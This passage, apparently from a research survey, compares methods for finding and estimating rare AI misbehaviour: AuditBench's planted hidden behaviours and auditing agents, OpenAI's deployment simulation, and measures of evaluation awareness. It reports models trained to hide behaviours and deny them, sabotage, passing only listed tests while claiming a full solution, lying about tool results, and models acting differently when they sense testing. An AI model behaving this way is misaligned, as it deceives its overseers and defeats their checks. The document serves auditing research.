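The measured rate depends heavily on the surrogate. Nemotron-Nano-9B gave overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and to 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 20 tokens to 80 lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 1% to 0.09%. A tester can still compare models by keeping the surrogate and settings the same. The ranking would show which models handle strange input badly, and might be different for normal messages.

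The chain of stages does not require strange prompts. Eshra and colleagues define the source of prompts separately from the method that estimates the rate, so a tester could replace the strings with messages from an ordinary generator. The difficulty is making small changes to a message without altering the distribution it came from. One option is to cut a message short and have the generator write a new ending, as Dorman and colleagues did with stories, but neither team has tried this on test prompts.

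## AuditBench, a trial on models with planted behaviours

RARETRAP and the other methods for estimating rates start from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed. Without that starting point, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. For example, when plain sampling found almost no goblins in four small models, nobody knew whether the models lacked the habit or the scenarios didn't include the conversations that bring it out.

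Researchers can test a search method by planting a behaviour in a model and having someone else look for it. If the planting worked and the search still fails, the problem is in the search. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a 2025 exercise in which four teams of researchers investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. People can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can do it repeatedly.

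In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended this kind of trial to 56 models with planted behaviours. Bloom's trial measured ten quirks, starting from the descriptions used to create them, whereas the AuditBench agent gets no description and has to discover the behaviour itself.

### Fourteen behaviours, planted in four ways

The 14 behaviours include flattering the user in almost every reply, increasing pep, defending the dignity of inanimate objects, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each one in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, which they trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

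AuditBench planted the behaviours in two ways. Some models learned a behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant demonstrates it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others learned from 40,000 invented documents about researchers observing the behaviour in PRISM-4.

At this stage an agent could sometimes have found a model's planted behaviour just by asking about it. The models trained on demonstrations admitted their behaviour in response to about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents in response to about 51%. The team therefore had another model press them for confessions, rewrote the replies to remove any admission, and used the cleaned replies for further training. Half of the models got only supervised fine-tuning on these replies. The other half got Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.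 Sheshadri and colleagues reported that KTO cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2% in the models they first released.

Two ways of planting and two ways of preventing confessions give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

### What the agent knows

The investigating agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. According to its instructions, its job is to find a specific misaligned behaviour that was deliberately inserted into PRISM-4. It must ignore ordinary refusals and garbled text, keep several hypotheses open, and compare each suspected trigger with a closely similar prompt and a neutral one. The instructions give no hint of what the behaviour is about.

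After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submits up to ten predictions of the planted behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the run a success if any of them matches it. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

These rules are generous. A real auditor doesn't know that there is something to find, and would still have a lot of checking to do after getting a list with one right answer and nine wrong ones. AuditBench also includes no models without planted behaviours, so it can't measure how often the agent would report one that isn't there.

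Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. Two benign models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since a method that wrongly flagged three-quarters of benign models would still clear both about one time in 16.

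### One prompt at a time, or a hundred

The agent can always hold ordinary conversations with the target and set its system prompt. Three of the extra tools change how the target produces text:

- *Prefilling* lets the agent write the beginning of the target's reply, which the target then continues.
- *User sampling* has the target write the user's message instead of the assistant's.
- *Text completion* drops the chat format and has the target continue a piece of raw text, such as the heading of a memo.

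In the plain versions, the agent makes every attempt itself. In the scaffolded versions, it can give a hint, and a generator (another copy of Haiku 4.5) writes 20 or 100 varied prompts. The software runs them all on the target and returns each prompt with its reply.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
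| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Results of a Petri search | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three techniques did not help when the agent tried one prompt at a time, but their scaffolded versions, which run prompts in bulk, added 16 to 23 points. This is partly because the agent used the plain versions poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway. The ranking of the three scaffolded tools is less reliable, because the 896 runs behind each figure come from only 56 models.

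The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the variety of replies and how much from their number. Only the agent's own tokens count toward its budget, so a single short call can return 100 replies. A fairer test of variety would give both versions the same number of replies from the target. The team also didn't test a scaffolded version of ordinary chat, so the results don't show how much the agent would gain from a hundred normal user messages. Most commercial interfaces offer little beyond normal messages.

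Much of the gain also depends on how the team planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. Continuing raw text is close to what the document-trained models were trained to do, so they may have been producing more text like their training documents.

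The models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO were the hardest. Nine of the 12 extra toolsets did worse than ordinary chat on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### From first prompts to verdict

One of the harmless behaviours is "contextual optimism", in which the model gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An agent could ask for feedback on a hundred business plans and get ordinary feedback, including criticism, each time, because the trigger is who the user is. The agent rarely found this behaviour when it had only ordinary chat.

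With scaffolded user sampling, the generator writes a set of varied openings, and the target fills in what a user might say next. The results include messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". The agent has not mentioned Anthropic, so the name stands out. The agent then sends similar messages as the user and gets effusive replies, but the replies are normal when it claims to work at other AI laboratories.

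The agent learns both the trigger and the behaviour from that contrast and includes them in its list of predictions. The judge compares the list with the true description and marks the run as a success. Among models given supervised fine-tuning not to confess, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations.

The method works because Anthropic researchers appeared often in the training material. A habit that a model picked up by accident, like the goblin habit in OpenAI's models, might leave no such clue in the user messages the model writes.

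### Evidence the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools that read or change the target's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features with readable labels, and an activation oracle is a model trained to describe activations in words. Such tools can point to a subject before the target has produced any unusual output about it.

For a model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. The autoencoder had listed features about AI governance, which led the agent to ask about that topic. But the agent also succeeded in 15 runs each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, without access to the model's activations.

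Across document-trained models with supervised fine-tuning, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The team had tuned its tools on 12 of the supervised fine-tuned models, which may explain part of the difference.

The team calls the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent concludes the "tool-to-agent gap". One planted behaviour was to write code that handles only the listed test cases of an impossible problem, then present it as a full solution. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the planted behaviour.

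The agent made a different mistake with the "increasing pep" behaviour. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy and gave the wrong answer.

A tool can also lead the agent away from methods that work. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, and agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. They found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering, which pushes the activations towards honest answers, harmed results the most. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated.

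### Better tools since February

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues gave the same agent a new tool, and it scored 59%. To build the tool, they planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama and trained a small add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. The next-best tool in their comparison scored 53%. The comparison used AuditBench's earlier figures, so the 59% is not directly comparable with the 58.0% in the table.

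Steering has improved too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% on the document-trained models with a new version of honesty steering, compared with 35% to 39% for the original. The poor result in the first trial was therefore due to that implementation, not to steering in general. Activation oracles have improved less, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still finds no clear gains from giving them to agents.

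These studies varied the investigator's tools more than the investigator itself. Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when the trial began, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less scaffolding. A stronger agent might well have recognised the pep.

### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

The main difficulty in AuditBench is thinking of the right situation. The model reliably gives the praise once a user claims to work at Anthropic. This resembles the patchy and all-or-nothing targets described earlier. The trial gives little evidence about finding a very rare habit spread evenly over all conversations. Ten scaffolded calls of 100 prompts each would probably miss such a habit, and the agent could easily overlook a single odd reply.

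Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to serve as a known answer. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed, and flattery and deference to users were among the failures. A model could fail because the planting was weak or because ordinary Qwen does much the same thing, and in either case it would be unfair to blame an agent for missing the behaviour. AuditBench's main results use Llama, where its team's own check found every behaviour above its normal rate.

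Planting a behaviour can also add unintended ones. In about 20% of the agent's transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues scanned, the target continued past the end of its reply and wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these cases came from KTO models, because 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, and the table above gives the new results.

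The training recipe can change which tools seem to work. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) made this point with three harmless quirks, planted in a small model using up to seven recipes. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of those models. The logit lens, a tool that converts activations into the words they point towards, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool can therefore look weak because planting the quirk damaged the model.

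Narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. Shenoy and colleagues ran a closely related test. When they planted a behaviour after training their add-on, the model described it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the model already had the behaviour before they trained the add-on, as it would with a natural habit, it described the behaviour in only 8% to 10%. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also describes it as unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

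Researchers can study a more natural behaviour by letting it arise from training instead of planting it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on, and it became willing to take harmful actions to get its reward. They then had to work out what it had learned, so this approach loses some of the certainty that makes planted behaviours useful.

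*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to elicit more than 1,300 unexpected patterns of behaviour that had not been planted. In one of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claims to have run code when it has not. Kane and colleagues' own test prompts did not elicit this behaviour. They then trained a small part of the model on examples of the false claim, and the model learned it far more readily than two other bad behaviours that Chowdhury and colleagues had searched for without success. This suggests a way to check for a behaviour without finding its trigger, but the tester has to guess the behaviour first.

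## OpenAI's comparison of pre-release estimates with real use

AuditBench can test whether a search finds a behaviour, because its builders know what they planted. Checking an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs requires its rate in real use, which outsiders rarely see but a developer can measure after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by a team at OpenAI in mid-2026, compares forecasts for new models with what those models later did in ChatGPT.

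### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, deployment simulation, needs no generator because real users have already written the prompts. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
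4. Have a judge check the replies for each behaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for pub quiz team names, got a list, and then asked for something more autumnal. The new model receives the whole exchange and answers the last request. The judge evaluates only that answer, so a goblin in the old model's list wouldn't count, though it might make the new model more likely to add another. The simulation stops after one reply because simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

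The team used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before replying. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and API traffic, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

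Of the 20 behaviours on the list, 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty. One form of dishonesty was claiming first-hand experience of the physical world, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it described a childhood in China as its own.

### Forecasts made before anyone saw the results

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, the team found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured its method.

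OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the previous model. The other uses Challenging Prompts, which are real ChatGPT messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports its models' scores on these prompts in its system cards and uses the scores in launch decisions.

The difficult prompts covered only nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of these rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

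Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied, and the team counted ties as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of ten changes and the difficult prompts on seven. A developer also can't know before release which behaviours will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

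### What difficult prompts say about frequency

GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of the difficult prompts about violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. In real use, the judge flagged disallowed sexual content more often than violence, in 110.2 of every 100,000 replies compared with 13.7. The failure rate on the difficult prompts was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence, so no single correction factor could convert the rates on difficult prompts into real rates.

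The team therefore fitted a separate line for each kind of content:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β.

Each line had two unknowns, which were fitted to only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the difficult prompts fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, and the forecast from the line was 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4 per 100,000, and the forecast from the simulation was 12.0.

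The simulation gave the better forecast for six of the nine kinds of content. On the team's main measure, its overall advantage had a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected the calculation after seeing the results. With the forecasts registered before release, the p-value was 0.13.

The study did not test prompts written by a model, such as Bloom's. OpenAI considered its difficult prompts a strong example of traditional testing because they at least came from real users. Model-written prompts are also designed to bring out the behaviour, which distorts the rates, and they may describe situations that seldom arise. It is reasonable to expect that their hit rates are no better as estimates of frequency, but this is an inference.

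### Little gain over the previous model's rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares 60 forecasts, covering 20 behaviours in three releases, with the rates in real use. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

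A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are always much more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a prediction that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The next table shows some of these rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.4 in real use | Simulation | GPT-5.2 in real use | Difficult prompts |
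|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | – |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | – |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | – |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 34.5 | 15.4 | 49.0 | – |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |

The simulation's best result was for lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. The real rate more than tripled, which could not have been predicted from GPT-5.2's rate alone, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate.

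To compare the methods overall, the team scored each forecast p against the K cases that the judge found in N real replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N.

A lower score means the forecast made the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would be better). Common behaviours influence this average the most. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

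The previous rate is a good estimate when a behaviour's rate changes little. The simulation had a smaller error than the previous rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. The method is still useful because a developer mainly wants warning of large changes, but a change it forecasts could be an error in the simulation.

### The 21-fold miss

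In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three here and not much more than five for any of the 20 behaviours.

To find out why the estimates differed from the real rates, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. These conversations came from the same user population and period as the real rates, so any difference had to come mainly from the replay. The researchers then compared this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of changes in what users wrote.

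Most of the largest errors came from the replay. If it had matched the real system perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. The fix is encouraging, but another round of blind forecasts would be better evidence that the large errors are gone.

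For a typical behaviour, the real rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI was changing system prompts. The researchers now think that forecasts based on the most recent conversations would have been better than those based on the long period they used.

The same judge produced both the forecast and the real-use figure, so their agreement doesn't prove that the judge was right. It flagged extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. A judge that wrongly flagged one in every 22,000 harmless replies would produce about that rate even if none of the replies contained extremism, and it would probably make similar mistakes on the replays. OpenAI had checked its judges for earlier system cards but acknowledges that they may be imperfect.

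### Behaviours too rare to appear

The team also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 0.003%. To set that threshold, the team assumed its auditor would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. It allowed for up to ten new behaviours and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, which leaves 0.5% for each.

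A behaviour that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Twenty cases in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. By the rule of three, the same sample has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour nearly seven times rarer. The team set a stricter condition because an auditor reading such a large sample could easily overlook a single case.

The auditor found nothing new in the real conversations, as predicted. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. The threshold is higher before release because there are fewer conversations to replay. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.01% for 200,000 conversations, the size of the GPT-5.2 sample.

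Little evidence supports the assumption about the auditor. In a retrospective test, the auditor would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But this was an easy case, because calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the simulations. The goblin habit also grew with GPT-5.1, but the study had no category for it, and an auditor looking for misalignment might reasonably have ignored a few odd metaphors.

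A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Finding it takes targeted prompts, such as those from Bloom or BLOOM-WILT. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to red teaming and targeted tests. The researchers suggest replaying risky conversations more often and then correcting for the extra sampling, much as in importance sampling. This would still miss failures that depend on a new feature, because no old conversation used it.

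### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

Realistic conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness, which can make a model look safer in a test than it is. The team measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- *Detection.* A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole conversation and decides whether it came from a test or from real use.
- *Stated awareness.* A monitor reads the target model's reasoning and looks for explicit statements that it is being evaluated.
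- *Metagaming.* Another monitor looks for any reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the target.

The traditional tests included coding and mathematics benchmarks as well as tests of scheming and reward hacking.

| Measure | Real use | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5.4% | 98.9–100% |
| Stated awareness | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

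The detector classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same percentage as for real conversations. The simulation's rates on the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

Detection measures what a model can work out when asked, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question. It doesn't show that the target noticed the clues or changed its behaviour because of them. Stated awareness comes closer to showing this, but a monitor can't find a suspicion that the target never writes down. Some apparent mistakes in real use were understandable, because users do test a model's abilities or paste in their homework.

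The table doesn't show why the difficult prompts forecast poorly. They were not among the traditional tests in this comparison, and they should contain fewer signs of a test because they came from real conversations. Their main weakness is how OpenAI selected them. Invented scenarios can have problems with both selection and signs of a test.

### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Outside testers can replay conversations from WildChat, but not ChatGPT's private ones. OpenAI had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Estimates based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data.

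*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison of estimated and real rates to five OpenAI models, using conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. The conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though no model in the original data had behaved that way.

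For six behaviours more typical of agents using tools, such as misstating a tool's results, the estimates' errors were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat has few conversations in which agents use tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, since a judge can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing them.

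OpenAI's post also compares its results with those from model-written tests. OpenAI had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, in which an auditor model writes the conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

Invented conversations can therefore give much the same overall ranking as real ones, even if their hit rates don't show how often behaviours occur in real use. But the agreement may come from ordinary faults, such as making up facts, that affect both scores. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's total may then be a weaker measure of the rare and serious behaviours Petri was built to find. The two sets of scores also followed a similar trend over time, which would produce some agreement by itself.

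### Simulation in the autumn system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses deployment simulation for coding agents inside the company. Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent reads files, runs commands and makes changes. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Another model therefore simulates the results of the agent's actions, using a copy of the original files and a record of the original run.

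The earlier study tested this approach by showing a judge a real run and a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 42.6%.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. If the two counts are independent, the 95% interval for this fall is about 30% to 69%. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials.

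This forecasts the change between two models when OpenAI's own staff use them. OpenAI describes it as an additional signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for the public. For disallowed content, the card gives scores on difficult prompts, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also includes a section on challenging prompts.

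Evaluation awareness has become a larger problem for the simulation too. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might.

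Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relayed OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

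## How the eight cases compare

The methods described so far differ in what they ask the target, what they count and how they check the result.

| Case | Generator's input | Adapts to the target? | Access needed | What counts as a hit | Sample budget | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | A list heading, sometimes with earlier questions | Only in the later versions | Replies | Classifier score of at least 0.5 | 500,000 questions | A classifier trained on labelled chats |
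| Jones and colleagues | A domain, tone and style from a grid | No | Token probabilities | Elicitation probability above a threshold | 100 to 1,000 prompts, to forecast up to 90,000 | Probabilities measured in the larger set |
| Bloom | A behaviour description and optional examples | Only within a conversation | Replies | Judge score of 7 or more | 300 rollouts per model and behaviour | 40 hand-scored transcripts and ten planted quirks |
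| BLOOM-WILT | A behaviour description, earlier transcripts and their scores | Yes | Token probabilities | No threshold: average score of the rollouts kept | 500 rollouts per model and behaviour | Two judge models |
| Rahn and colleagues | A category of query | Yes | Replies | No threshold: average score of 16 queries | Up to 102,400 queries | A reward model, plus a second judge for two categories |
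| Rate estimation | Fixed prompts, or random numbers in RARETRAP | Only RARETRAP | Token probabilities, or only replies for RARETRAP | Judge's verdict, or length of reply | Hundreds to thousands of replies per estimate | Plain sampling |
| AuditBench | A hint from the investigating agent | Yes | Replies, and activations for some tools | One of ten guesses is right | 25,000 agent tokens per run | The planted behaviour |
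| Deployment simulation | No generator: real conversations | No | Replies, and private reasoning for some behaviours | Judge flags the final reply | About 1.3 million conversations over four releases | The same judge's rate in real use |

The hit rates cannot be ranked together because the studies count hits differently. Most also treat a model's verdict as the truth. Jones and colleagues avoided this by measuring the probability of a known letter, and RARETRAP can measure the length of a reply. AuditBench uses a model as a judge, but only to compare a guess with a known answer.

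### One set of replies, several hit rates

Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts to a target model, samples ten replies to each, and finds goblins in 40 of the 1,000 replies. Five prompts produced five of these replies each, 15 produced one each, and the other 80 produced none.

| Way of counting | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Per reply | 4% |
| Per prompt, if at least half its replies are hits | 5% |
| Best of 5 replies to each prompt | about 12.5% |
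| Best of 10 replies to each prompt | 20% |

The per-reply rate is closest to what users would see if they typed prompts like these. The best-of-10 rate suits a tester who wants an example of the behaviour, or a study of attackers who keep trying. Comparing one method's best-of-10 rate with another's per-reply rate is misleading.

BLOOM-WILT's plain baseline shows the same effect in real scores. Keeping the best of five rollouts per scenario, instead of a single one, raised the average presence score for self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B from 23.5% to 46.8%. Skapars and Manino also report that their full method found several transcripts with the maximum score for each of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, including goblins in Gemma, where its average score was only 12%.

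The unit can even change which method scores higher. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for questions that models answer wrongly and compared their method with PAIR, the basis of BLOOM-WILT's adaptive input. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday common sense, Llama 3.1 8B got 35% of PAIR's generated questions wrong and 75% of PROBELLM's. But PAIR's final success rate, which counts eventual success, was 99%. Comparing that figure with the 75% would wrongly favour PAIR for producing many failures from a fixed number of questions.

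### What a budget leaves out

Many studies measure effort by the number of queries to the target, but the generator and judge also cost money. An adaptive generator is especially expensive because it reads earlier transcripts before it writes. The following comparison is invented and gives costs in cents per test.

| | Fixed generator | Adaptive generator |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 0.1 | 3 |
| Target | 1 | 1 |
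| Judge | 1 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 2% | 4% |
| Cost per hit, target only | 50 | 25 |
| Cost per hit, everything | 105 | 125 |

Counting only the target's replies makes the adaptive generator look twice as efficient. Counting everything makes it slightly worse.

The judge and supporting tools can use most of the tokens in a test case. In one of the settings that *PROBELLM* reports, a test case used about 4,860 tokens on average. The judge accounted for 29% of them, and tools for writing questions and checking answers, such as web search, for another 46%.

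The equal running times in Skapars and Manino's comparison include the generator, judge and target, but not tuning. Trying all eight tilting strengths, with five rollouts for each of the 15 tuning scenarios, would take 600 rollouts for one model and behaviour, compared with 500 in the test itself. The search often stopped early, and a tester who reuses a setting can skip tuning, but someone testing a new behaviour would have to do it.

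Even the number of target replies is an unreliable unit of comparison. In the comparison described earlier, one tilted reply matched 24 plain replies from three-turn conversations. For the same model and behaviour, it matched 898 plain replies when they all had to answer the same single message. The later turns probably make the behaviour much easier to bring out. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, the single-message figure ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5.

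### Three families of method on the same tasks

The multi-turn study by Huang and colleagues is useful here because it puts several kinds of method through the same tasks. It sorts them by how they use the target:

- *Prior knowledge* methods write tests without consulting the target. The study used fixed conversations from existing benchmarks and a small generator with written instructions.
- *Offline* methods learn from replies the target has already given to other prompts. Here the researchers trained a generator on 140,000 WildChat conversations for each target.
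- *Online* methods send the target their own prompts and learn from its replies. The researchers trained generators by reinforcement learning to write one or two messages.

One task was to make the target withdraw a correct answer, using 73 conversations. Another was to make it forget a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a dislike of brown, using 20 conversations. The last was to elicit 574 harmful statements. The success rates in the table are averages over five target models.

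| Method | Withdraws a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Makes a harmful statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: fixed benchmark | 4.4% | 25.0% | – |
| Prior: instructions only | 1.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Offline | 10.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| Online, one message | 41.8% | 14.6% | 76.8% |
| Online, two messages | 38.7% | 19.3% | 35.0% |

The study's headline averages of 45%, 19% and 77% use the result from the better of the two online methods for each target. A tester would have to train both generators to get those rates, which would take roughly twice the resources or more.

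Its summary also says that fixed benchmarks found few or no failures. That is true of withdrawn answers, where the benchmark found none in three of the five targets. On forgotten preferences, the benchmark did better on average than either online method. It succeeded in 35% to 40% of cases on the three smaller targets but only 5% on the two larger ones, where the online methods did better. With 20 conversations, each one changes the rate by five percentage points, so none of these differences is very reliable.

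Huang and colleagues count only unique queries to the target. For withdrawn answers, their training settings imply at most 73 × 3 × 32, or 7,008, one-message queries per target: three passes through the conversations, with 32 attempts at each. Relating queries to success gives a lopsided picture:

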